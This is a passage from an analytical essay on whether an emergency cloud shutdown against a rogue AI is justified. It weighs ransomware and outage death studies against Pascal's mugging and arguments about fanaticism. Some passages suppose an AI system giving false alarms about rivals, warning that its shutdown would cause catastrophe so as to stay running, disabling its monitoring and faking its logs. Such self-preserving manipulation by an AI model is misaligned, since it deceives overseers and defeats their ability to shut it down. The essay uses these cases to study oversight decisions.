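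If 100 on that index means the expected number of deaths, these trusts had about 7 per cent more deaths over the whole year. One week's disruption could account for that only if deaths that week ran at nearly five times the normal rate, which hospitals would surely have noticed. Longer-lasting disruption might explain part of the difference. More probably, the trusts were already different. None of the affected organisations had installed a software update that the NHS's technology body had told them to apply, and a trust that neglects its computers may have other weaknesses that the analysis didn't capture. Checking whether the same trusts already had a high index in 2015 would help settle this. Zhang and colleagues make no causal claim and say the association needs further investigation. The association is a poor basis for estimating how many people died, though it is a reason not to treat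 the 2019 result as proof that nobody did.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, based on scans of internet-facing services that the researchers were already running to detect ransomware. Of roughly 1,100 services that stopped responding, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Among the services whose recovery the researchers could time, 58 per cent were back within six hours and 8 per cent took more than two days. The researchers had no data on patients, so the study shows how far an outage can spread in one night but not whether anyone died as a result.

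CrowdStrike's update crashed about 60 per cent of the 14,500 devices at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. Its staff report in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) that care continued largely as usual. The update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the system. Patient records stayed available throughout, and nurses could reach them on mobile phones when the nearest computer had failed. A cloud shutdown would instead leave the ward computers working but make the records unavailable.

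### Deaths that someone has confirmed

Studies of this kind estimate how many more people died than usual, but don't identify them. Confirmed individual cases are much rarer. In 2024 ransomware struck Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to cancel transfusions and operations. Straw and colleagues count 170 incidents of patient harm from that attack and one confirmed death.

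The evidence in other cases is weaker. The review relies on news reports for the death of a woman in Germany whose emergency care was delayed. An American lawsuit linking an attack to a baby's death ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish the cause. After WannaCry, Britain's National Audit Office said that NHS organisations had reported no harm to patients.

Official records probably miss some deaths. Straw and colleagues also searched Reddit, where hospital staff described patients dying because nobody could reach the right doctor, or because a door-access system had failed. Several said they had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. We can't count deaths from anonymous posts, and a grieving colleague may blame the computers for a death that would have happened anyway. But the shortage of confirmed cases is not good evidence that few people died, because a hospital that loses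 its computers also loses its usual way of reporting incidents.

### How a planned shutdown differs from an attack

The authorities could make a shutdown less harmful than ransomware. With a few hours' warning, hospitals could print medication lists, postpone operations and call in extra staff. Officials could keep ambulance dispatch running if they were sure the suspect system couldn't reach it. Nobody would have encrypted the hospitals' data, so staff could use the records again once the power was back. The hypothetical shutdown would last three days, whereas Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful ransomware attack.

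Each of these advantages could disappear. A warning to hundreds of hospitals might also reach the AI, which is a reason not to give one. Exempting some machines might leave the AI somewhere to run. If the authorities followed Gruetzemacher's advice to wait until someone had verified that the threat was gone, hospitals would not know when the shutdown would end. The shorter duration may also help less than it appears to. Patients already in the hospital when its computers fail often leave within a few days, so a 24-day outage may expose them for little longer than a three-day one.

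A shutdown would be worse than most attacks in that it could leave patients with no other hospital to go to. Ransomware usually disables one organisation while others take its patients. The San Diego attack disabled hospitals that treated a quarter of the county's inpatients, which was enough to crowd nearby emergency departments. A cloud region might serve most of the hospitals in a city, so if it were shut down, an ambulance turned away from one hospital would arrive at another with the same problem. Ghafur and colleagues calculated that if WannaCry had infected every English trust, about 21,000 fewer people would have attended emergency departments that week, and wrote that nobody understood what would have happened to those people. Rural patients may already have no alternative. Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural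 victims of ransomware than for urban ones.

### A range for the invented case

The American figures, 69 to 76 deaths across 163 hospitals, work out to a little under half a death per hospital. They cover only Medicare patients, who are more likely than most patients to die in hospital. If including everyone else doubles or triples the figure, a ransomware attack kills roughly one person per hospital on average. At that rate, the invented toll of 200 deaths would mean that about 200 hospitals were affected as badly as the average hospital hit by ransomware.

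| Assumption about the shutdown | Deaths per hospital | Deaths at 200 hospitals | Break-even probability if 8 billion lives are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good warning, vital systems exempt, power back on time | 0.1 | 20 | 1 in 400 million |
| As harmful as an average ransomware attack | 1 | 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| As harmful as a severe attack, with no neighbours to help | 3 | 600 | 1 in 13 million |

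A reasonable range for 200 hospitals is 20 to 600 deaths. The lowest figure is a judgement based on how well hospitals coped with CrowdStrike's update and the absence of any visible rise in emergency-department deaths during WannaCry. The highest multiplies the average by 1.6, to account for the severe attacks in the American draft, and then doubles it because overloaded hospitals could not transfer patients. The doubling is a guess, since no study has measured an outage that left a whole city without a working hospital system. A shutdown lasting weeks could cause more than 600 deaths.

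This uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty about the catastrophe. In the worked example, the shutdown was expected to save 4,000 lives, which is more than any figure in the table. The corrected inputs lowered the saving to 148 lives, so the choice then depends on D. The shutdown would pass if it killed 20 people and fail if it killed 200. Better evidence about hospitals would therefore change the decision only if the expected saving were between 20 and 600 lives. Researchers can narrow that range by studying more outages, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate q.

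### In what sense the deaths are certain

People who say that a shutdown would cause "certain deaths" could mean that somebody will die, that a known number of people will die, or that particular people will die. The evidence supports only the first of these, strongly but not conclusively.

Suppose the expected toll is 20 deaths, the lowest in the table, and that it comes from a small extra risk to each of many thousands of patients. If those risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 500 million. With an expected toll of 200, it is far smaller. But these figures assume the estimated toll is right, and that estimate comes from ransomware attacks, which a planned shutdown only partly resembles. An adviser who saw a one in ten chance that well-prepared hospitals would lose nobody could be at most 90 per cent confident that the shutdown would kill anyone. For a sudden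 shutdown of records, dispatch and scans at 200 hospitals, one in ten seems too high, and it is fair to call at least one death "nearly certain".

The number of deaths is uncertain by a factor of about 30, and nobody could identify the victims when the authorities ordered the shutdown. Most would never be identified. One extra death at a hospital over three days would be hard to distinguish from the hospital's usual deaths, and an inquiry might confirm only a handful out of 200. The investigation of the London attack confirmed one death. Some victims would have had only weeks to live anyway, while others, such as a trauma patient whose blood transfusion came too late, might have lost decades of life.

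The 200 expected deaths and the 4,000 expected lives saved are based on very different probabilities. By the advisers' numbers, the shutdown would almost certainly kill somebody without averting anything. Studies of hospitals can't settle whether that difference should count morally once the expected values are known.

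## Pascal's mugging and claims that grow faster than their evidence

Studies of hospitals put rough limits on how many people a shutdown could kill, but no record limits how many it might save. Once the calculation includes people who do not yet exist, anyone who wants the region switched off can describe a larger catastrophe for the shutdown to prevent. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about claims of this kind. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

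The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. With three, the result is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and four arrows give a far larger number still. You will think it very unlikely that the stranger can do what he says. But even if you put the probability at a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives so many expected deaths that the calculation favours paying. Yudkowsky would not pay, and he published the case because he could not say which step in the reasoning was wrong.

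*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, and Pascal sensibly answers that this promise is much less credible. So the mugger claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which comes to 100 expected days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

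Pascal gets into trouble when he assigns a single probability to every possible promise before hearing any of them. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, compare this to a game of naming the higher number, in which the second player always wins. In their own dialogue, Pascal refuses to give odds until he knows the reward.

### Why the stakes can outgrow the probability

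Waiting to hear the promise before setting a probability helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. A standard rule for setting prior probabilities (those assigned before seeing evidence) favours simple hypotheses. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, or binary digit, in the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts at about one in a million.

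*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how a mugger can get round this penalty. If he offers to save a googol lives, a 1 followed by 100 zeros, a description 332 bits long makes the offer improbable enough to cancel its size, and a full account of his universe and intentions would surely be longer than that. If he instead offers to save a googolplex lives, a 1 followed by a googol zeros, cancelling the offer would take more than a googol bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet "googolplex" has a short definition, so the new claim is hardly more complicated than the old one, and its probability is barely lower even though the promised benefit is enormously larger.

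De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that an agent who took all such hypotheses seriously would have no well-defined expected utilities. The agent in the theorem considers every environment that a computer program could describe and that fits its observations. It gives each one a positive probability, no smaller than a lower bound that a computer could calculate. Its utility function, which measures how good or bad each outcome is, is also computable and has no limit. De Blanc constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose stakes repeatedly grow faster than their probabilities can shrink. For infinitely many of them, the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1 or at most −1, so the sum that defines expected utility never settles on a total.

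The agent then has no expected values to compare, so it cannot rank its options. A computable utility function avoids this only if it is bounded, meaning no outcome counts for more than some fixed amount. In a follow-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) suggested that a bound may be the simplest remedy, although the agent could also consider fewer hypotheses.

The theorem does not apply to the shutdown formula as long as S is a fixed number. Eight billion is about 2³³, so under the simplicity rule 33 bits of description offset it, and 173 bits offset even 10⁵² future lives. Yudkowsky criticises Bostrom's dialogue on the same ground, because the promise there is only 10¹⁸ days and he would readily put the chance that a random stranger has magic powers below one in 10¹⁸. De Blanc's result is therefore not a problem for officials who count only living people,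 but it is for officials who are willing to count any harm that anybody can describe.

### A penalty for claiming to affect many people

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different rule, which *Pascal's Muggle* calls a leverage penalty. In a world of 10ⁿ people, very few can each control the fate of all the others, so before seeing any evidence you should put your chance of being one of those few at about one in 10ⁿ. Multiplying that chance by 10ⁿ lives gives about one expected life, whatever n is, so a mugger gains nothing by claiming that more lives are at stake.

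The penalty can also block good evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a Muggle, the Harry Potter term for a person without magic. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers, but the Muggle still refuses to pay. The penalty justifies his refusal, because he would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome odds of one in a googolplex, and no human could take in that much. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects those too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants, which would give people now alive too much influence. A penalty that prevents someone from learning physics because of its moral consequences can't be right as it stands.

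Yudkowsky offers a partial repair that keeps the penalty but lets evidence raise the probability in the usual way. If a hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is telling the truth, the expected benefit rises from one life to a billion, and the Muggle should pay. His decision then depends on the strength of the evidence, not the number of lives claimed. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever, because the Muggle pays while still practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky would rather conclude that the original probability was a mistake. He describes the problem as wide open, and he thinks the leverage penalty also needs the simplicity rule, because otherwise the expected values still add up to infinity.

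At smaller scales, the penalty does not block evidence in this way. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 100 billion humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those humans is about one in 10⁶⁸, but 226 bits of evidence overcome it, and looking around a room on Earth provides that much. If 8 billion lives were at stake, 33 bits would be enough.

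In the cloud region case, the penalty makes an unsupported claim of catastrophe worth one expected life, against 200 expected deaths from the shutdown. The authorities would need evidence roughly 200 times more likely if the shutdown would avert a catastrophe than if it would not, whether the claim involves 8 billion lives or 10⁵². But the figure of 200 assumes that the prior chance is exactly one in N, where N is the number of people affected. Yudkowsky's rough version allows anything up to 100 in N. At that limit, the unsupported claim is worth 100 expected lives, and a ratio of two to one would be enough. The penalty stops people from gaining influence by naming bigger numbers, but it does not settle how much evidence a shutdown requires.

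### A mugging without magic

Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, builds a mugging from published estimates of humanity's future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, he says, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys him a pint, the vaccine will be ready in time. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, or one in a quadrillion overall. But on Bostrom's conservative estimate, humanity's survival would preserve ten quadrillion future lives, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

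Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and puts the chance at 99 per cent. That cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life, which is still a great deal for £2, so Pascal pays. (The mugger converts the tenth of a life to 200 days, but at his own figure of 20,000 days to a life it should be 2,000.)

Balfour's example casts doubt on the claim that only absurdly large numbers cause trouble. A strict simplicity rule might well give the brewery story a probability far below one in a quadrillion, but people don't calculate their probabilities that way. They pick numbers that sound dismissive, such as Pascal's one in a billion and one in a million, and stakes of 10¹⁶ outweigh even the product of those two. An adviser who says "one in a billion" about a rogue AI may mean only that the idea is ridiculous, but the number enters the formula as if it were a measurement.

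The mugger adds that Pascal will now face a mugging every waking moment, because anything he does might slightly change the risk of extinction. If he maximises expected value, he must always choose whatever seems least likely to destroy humanity, and the mugger warns that this might even require murder. The authorities in the cloud case are close to that position, since the act they are considering will probably kill people.

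### Who could take advantage of an official

Suppose an official assumes that acting on any uncorroborated warning has a one in 10 billion chance of averting the catastrophe. If a caller warns of 8 billion deaths, a shutdown would save 0.8 lives in expectation, which does not justify killing 200 people. If the caller adds that extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected number of lives saved rises to a million. Yet the caller has provided no new information about any AI system and could say the same about any data centre.

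Several parties might want to make that call. A rival state could take a region offline without sending the kind of drones that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. A competitor could put another company's models out of service for three days. An AI system could raise a false alarm about a different system that stood in its way. It could also try to prevent its own shutdown by warning that this would set off something worse. That warning adds to h, the chance that the shutdown itself causes a catastrophe, and if S is large enough, even a tiny h outweighs everything else. An official who responds only to the size of the stakes could therefore leave a dangerous system running.

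A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that heeding such threats encourages people to make more of them. In the cloud region case, an official who gave in to five false callers in a year would cause about 1,000 deaths. A defender of expected value can reply that a competent calculation would include these deaths. But if S is enormous, 1,000 deaths are as negligible in that calculation as 200. The same reader made a better point, that a stream of false threats would interfere with the response to a real one. That harm is on the same scale as the claimed benefit, so a larger S doesn't make it negligible.

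Another reader observed that a liar can make the number up. A large figure is therefore no sign of honesty, and the official should judge whether the claim is true before considering its size.

### Stories in which the shutdown causes the catastrophe

The usual reply to Pascal's original wager is that there are many possible gods. One might send only atheists to heaven, and if such a god is as likely as the Christian one, the wager gives no reason to believe. A similar reply applies to shutdowns. For each speculative story in which switching off the region prevents a catastrophe, someone can invent another in which it causes one. The region might be running the programs that hold back a second, worse AI. A nuclear-armed state might mistake the blackout for the start of a war. Other AI systems might learn from the shutdown to hide what they are doing. If the two sets of stories cancel out,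 only the 200 deaths remain, and the authorities should leave the power on.

Hiller and Hasan defend this approach under the name "many muggers". The mugger draws Pascal's attention to one unlikely benefit of paying, and Pascal overlooks equally unlikely benefits of refusing. Another stranger might give him just as many days of bliss because he kept his wallet. Hiller and Hasan also treat the demand as evidence against the mugger. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a few livres, but a swindler would, so hearing the claim should not make Pascal more inclined to believe it.

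Yudkowsky finds it unbelievable that the opposing stories would balance exactly, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance would decide the choice. Balfour's Pascal tries the reply that such stories cancel out when he is choosing between two shops. Driving to one of them might kill an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty, but that shop's pale blue packaging might calm a future leader who would otherwise make a rash decision. The mugger answers that having a story on each side does not make the two equally likely.

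For the cloud region, the opposing stories need not balance exactly. If S is 8 billion, the stories that favour the shutdown matter only if their combined probability exceeds that of the opposing ones by at least one in 40 million. If S is 10¹⁶, a difference of two in 10¹⁴ is enough, and nobody could rule that out. Even one in 40 million is too small a difference for anyone to detect between two sets of invented stories. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal need not prove the two sides equally likely, as long as he has no reason to favour one. This seems right for invented stories, since an official who killed 200 people over a difference that nobody could detect would be acting on a guess. Hiller and Hasan accept that a real reason to favour one side would change the answer.

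Their dialogue includes a case in which such a reason exists. Pascal worries that the mugger will knock him out. The blow could land at any of countless instants, and a blow at any particular one is extremely improbable, but Pascal should still step back because that makes a blow less likely at every instant. No matching set of possibilities makes standing still safer. The same can be true of a shutdown. If engineers can see a suspect system copying itself between machines in the region, cutting the power makes further copying there less likely while the outage lasts. The unsupported story about nuclear war would then no longer balance the case for acting. It would count again if a nuclear-armed neighbour had announced that it would treat a blackout as an attack.

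### Misuse of the label

Many people now use "Pascal's mugging" to dismiss concern about AI catastrophe altogether. Yudkowsky has written that this use makes him regret inventing the term. He complains that people apply it whenever a charitable appeal with high stakes makes them feel mugged, whatever the probability. He thinks the flaw in Pascal's wager is the low probability, and high stakes do not imply a low probability. He also sees no need to pursue tiny chances, because he expects people alive today to find plenty of moderately likely ways to affect the future.

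The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* similarly complains that people use the label when a conclusion would require them to change their lives, even if the risk is about 10 per cent. It suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk above one in 10,000 as a mugging, a threshold a hundred times higher than Lewis's one in a million.

These complaints are fair when applied to AI risk as a whole but not, as Thornley argues, to a single act with only a minute chance of changing that risk. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also objected that critics often have in mind the small probability that septillions of people will ever live. A high risk of near-term extinction makes such a future even less likely, which strengthens the comparison with Pascal. That criticism applies to a defence of the shutdown that relies on 10⁵² future lives, but not to one that counts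 only people alive today.

### Telling a mugging from a warning

Officials who receive an alarm could ask the following questions before they multiply anything.

| Question | Answer typical of a mugging | Answer typical of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Would the shutdown still be worthwhile if the catastrophe killed a million people and not everyone? | No | Yes |
| Could someone make the same claim about any other data centre? | Yes | No, the evidence concerns a particular system in this region |
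| Can someone who gains nothing from the shutdown check the evidence? | No, or the claimant says there is no time | Yes, at least in part |
| Is there equally good evidence that the shutdown would cause a catastrophe? | Yes, because there is none for either | No |
| What finding would make the claimant withdraw? | None | One that the claimant can describe in advance |

An anonymous message saying that some AI in the region is about to kill everyone does badly on every question. A report from engineers who have watched a system disable its own monitoring and lock out its operators does much better. If that evidence supports a 1 per cent difference-making probability, as in the earlier example, the shutdown would save 10,000 lives in expectation even if the catastrophe killed only a million people.

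The questions are not foolproof. An AI system that controls its own logs could fake or erase the evidence, so officials would want records from equipment it cannot reach. Checking also takes time, and there may be very little if the alarm is true. The final question is also worth asking sceptics, because an official who can't describe any evidence that would justify a shutdown is in the same position as the Muggle under the torn sky.

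The advisers in the original worked example fall somewhere in between. They may be honest, with a real anomaly to report and nothing to gain. But the shutdown has only a five in 10 million chance of averting the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the shutdown would save half a life in expectation and cause 200 deaths. Their case therefore depends on the catastrophe killing more than 400 million people. Calling them muggers would be unfair, but better evidence of their honesty would not settle whether such a small chance can justify the deaths.

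## Whether a tiny chance can outweigh any certain loss

Suppose nobody disputed the advisers' numbers, and the shutdown really had a five in 10 million chance of averting the catastrophe. The case would no longer resemble Pascal's mugging, because nobody would be lying or guessing, but the authorities would still have to decide whether so small a chance is worth 200 deaths. Philosophers have mostly argued about an extreme version of that question, in which the certain loss can be as large, and the chance as small, as you like.

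Fanaticism is the view that a certain good, however large, is always worse than a tiny chance of some larger good, however tiny the chance. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) formally defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

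Anyone who maximises expected value and sees no limit to how valuable an outcome can be must accept that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can outweigh any certain loss. A chance ε of an outcome worth V has an expected value of ε × V, which exceeds a certain value v whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε. If v is 200 lives and ε is one in a trillion, any V above 200 trillion lives is enough. But if the most anyone could save is 8 billion lives, no chance below one in 40 million can outweigh the certain loss of 200. An official who counts only people now alive is therefore not a fanatic in this sense, even if she maximises expected value.

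Wilkinson illustrates the view with a donor who has $2,000. One charity would certainly save a life with the money by distributing malaria bednets. Another researches how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

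Wilkinson shares the common intuition that this is wrong, but he doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a reason to doubt the intuition, but a mistake about 1 per cent doesn't show that people are also mistaken about one in 10¹⁰⁰. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that long shots are worth taking only over many repetitions, and each of us lives once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, which together can provide the repetitions. Emergency shutdowns are far too rare to provide enough on their own, so his reply would have to count other people's long shots as well.

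### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

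| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years of life by 9.99 and looks very favorable. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

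There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept that every trade is an improvement and that a series of improvements always leaves you better off, so the last ticket is better than the first. The same reasoning works for any starting prize and any final probability, so this response leads to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The second, called timidity, is to refuse one of the trades and hold that, at some point in the series, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The third is to accept every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, then the first beats the third. Someone who did this could finish with the last ticket, pay to get the first one back, and start trading again.

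Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the first two responses and leave the third to others. They argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might think this no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in 100 saves only 999. This raffle is surely better than the original. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the other to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the unlucky wins save nobody, and there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Each change saves one fewer person in the unlucky wins and ten times as many in the other wins, which are much more likely. The timid person must deny that every change is an improvement or give up transitivity.

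### When the choice is between losses

A shutdown averts a loss, so the relevant version of fanaticism concerns harms. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines negative fanaticism as the view that, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss that is worse to risk at that probability than the smaller loss is to suffer for certain. In his everyday example, Kayla has a slight cough, probably from an allergy, and misses her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Kayla isn't a fanatic, but a negative fanatic would make the same kind of sacrifice however small the probability, if the possible loss were large enough.

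The reasoning behind the devil's trades also applies to losses. A 99.9 per cent chance of 2,000 deaths is worse than 200 certain deaths, a 99.8 per cent chance of 20,000 is worse still, and so on. To avoid negative fanaticism without giving up transitivity, you must be negatively timid, which means that at some point you would refuse to make a disaster vastly smaller if that made it slightly more likely.

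Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity even harder to accept than the ordinary kind. The most natural defence of timidity is that extra good things eventually add almost no value. That has some appeal for extra years of happy life, but further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. Negative timidity also involves seeking risk. If the shutdown would remove the whole risk of catastrophe, the authorities are choosing between 200 certain deaths and a small chance of 8 billion. Leaving the power on is then the gamble, and the shutdown is more like insurance. An objector may answer that she is refusing to kill patients, not seeking risk, but then her objection is to killing, not to acting on small probabilities.

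The trades put less pressure on the objector than they seem to, because the toll reaches the number of people who could die while the probability is still high. Starting from 200 deaths, seven tenfold increases bring the toll to 2 billion, when the probability is still 99.3 per cent. An eighth would require 20 billion victims, more people than are alive. Even if the toll could include Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives, only 49 increases would be possible, and the probability would still be 95 per cent.

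Getting from 200 certain deaths to a five in 10 million chance of 8 billion deaths requires much smaller increases. It would take about 14,500 steps, each making the disaster 0.1 per cent less likely and only about 0.12 per cent larger. Someone could deny that these steps make things worse while agreeing that steps with a tenfold increase would. She would not be timid, because timidity means that no increase is ever enough.

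### Multiplying everything by 200

Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism uses a chain of trades like the devil's, but he admits that a determined opponent can refuse one of the trades. His second argument relies on a principle he calls scale independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, he thinks it should remain so when every outcome becomes twice or 200 times as valuable.

Suppose an official rejects fanaticism and thinks a one in a billion chance of saving lives, however many, could never justify 200 certain deaths. She might still accept one certain death for the same chance of saving some enormous number of people, N. Multiplying the deaths and the lives saved by 200 gives 200 certain deaths for a one in a billion chance of saving 200 × N people. She refuses this, although it is the same choice on a larger scale.

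She could avoid the inconsistency by refusing to accept even a headache for such a chance. But then her preferences would have to change sharply somewhere between one in a billion and certainty. Suppose we divide that range into a series of probabilities, as close together as we like. If, for every neighbouring pair, some large enough benefit at the lower probability were better than some small benefit at the higher one, scale independence would extend this to benefits of any size, and a chain of improvements would lead back to fanaticism. So there must be a neighbouring pair where no benefit at the lower probability is better than any benefit at the higher one. If that pair were 1 per cent and 1.0001 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of saving humanity would be no better than a 1.0001 per cent chance of curing one headache.

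The official's best reply is to reject scale independence. Wilkinson supports it with totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the total value of all the lives in it. As he understands it, totalism compares differences in value but has no natural unit or absolute zero, so nothing can depend on whether the numbers are large or small. Someone who thinks that 200 deaths have moral significance of their own can adopt a theory with fixed units. Wilkinson considers such a theory needlessly complicated, which is a much milder criticism than calling it inconsistent.

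His objection to sharp breaks is more persuasive, because nobody can estimate probabilities finely enough to know which side of a break they are on. Fanatics also need some precision, but not much. Weighing 200 deaths against 8 billion, a fanatic who maximises expected value needs to know only whether the difference-making probability, q, is above one in 40 million.

### A game better than all its prizes

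Fanaticism has problems of its own, most of which appear in the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on without end), so the expected value is infinite. A fanatic who maximises expected value will therefore prefer playing the game to any prize she could win, and would give back whatever she had won to play again.

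Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic faces this problem, whether or not she maximises expected value. By the definition of fanaticism, for any prize there is a second so large that a 50% chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a 25% chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that combines these chances is better than every one of its prizes.

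Such a game brings two attractive principles into conflict. The first is that an option sure to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. The fanatic needs this principle to show that the whole game is at least as good as any one of the chances it contains. The second is that an option better than every possible result of another is better than that other option. For the fanatic, the game is better than each of its own possible results, so the second principle implies that it is better than itself. A fanatic must therefore reject one of the two principles, while the main timid theories can keep both.

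Infinite goods make the problem worse. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite good to any certain finite good. An infinite good would be better still, so she must also prefer any chance of one, however small, to any certain finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. They imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible, and can spend their resources either on building a utopia or on looking for a way around the impossibility. If they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably search forever.

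An obsession with infinite value might change few decisions in practice. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever helps civilisation survive and flourish will usually also improve its chances of achieving something infinite. But the reasons for those decisions would be strange. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor one. An official with this obsession would care about 8 billion deaths mainly because they might prevent an infinite future, and the 200 patients would hardly matter except through their effect on that chance. Anyone who defends the shutdown by appealing to fanaticism must explain why the calculation stops at 8 billion.

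### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Wilkinson's third argument, which he thinks is the most powerful, begins with an old objection to the theory that we should raise the average happiness of everyone who ever lives. On that theory, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

Beckstead and Thomas had already shown that timid people face a similar problem. In the following example, the numbers count lives saved or lives that exist anyway, and nobody here can affect the distant galaxy.

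| | Probability 1% | Probability 0.0001% | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Second option | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| First option plus galaxy | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The first option is obviously better, since it offers a much greater chance of saving many more people. With the galaxy included, the choice is between a 1 per cent chance of about a billion lives and a 1.0001 per cent chance of 1,000. A timid person thinks no increase in lives can make up for the slightly lower probability. For some numbers of this kind, she must therefore deny that the first option is better, which makes her choice depend on people whom neither option affects.

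This argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that separability is false if we accept stochastic dominance and value depends only on the number of happy lives. Stochastic dominance, which even most critics of expected value accept, implies that one option is better than another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Russell's proof builds on earlier work that Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics.

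Wilkinson restates the proof with two equally good bets on a single coin. One lets you play the St Petersburg game if the coin lands heads, and the other if it lands tails. Now suppose that, whichever bet you choose, a distant galaxy receives whatever the heads bet would win. If you choose the heads bet, the combined winnings are equally likely to be nothing or double the prize, while if you choose the tails bet, exactly one of the two games pays out however the coin lands.

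| Total value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet plus galaxy | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ⅛ | Same for both |
| Tails bet plus galaxy | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | Same for both |

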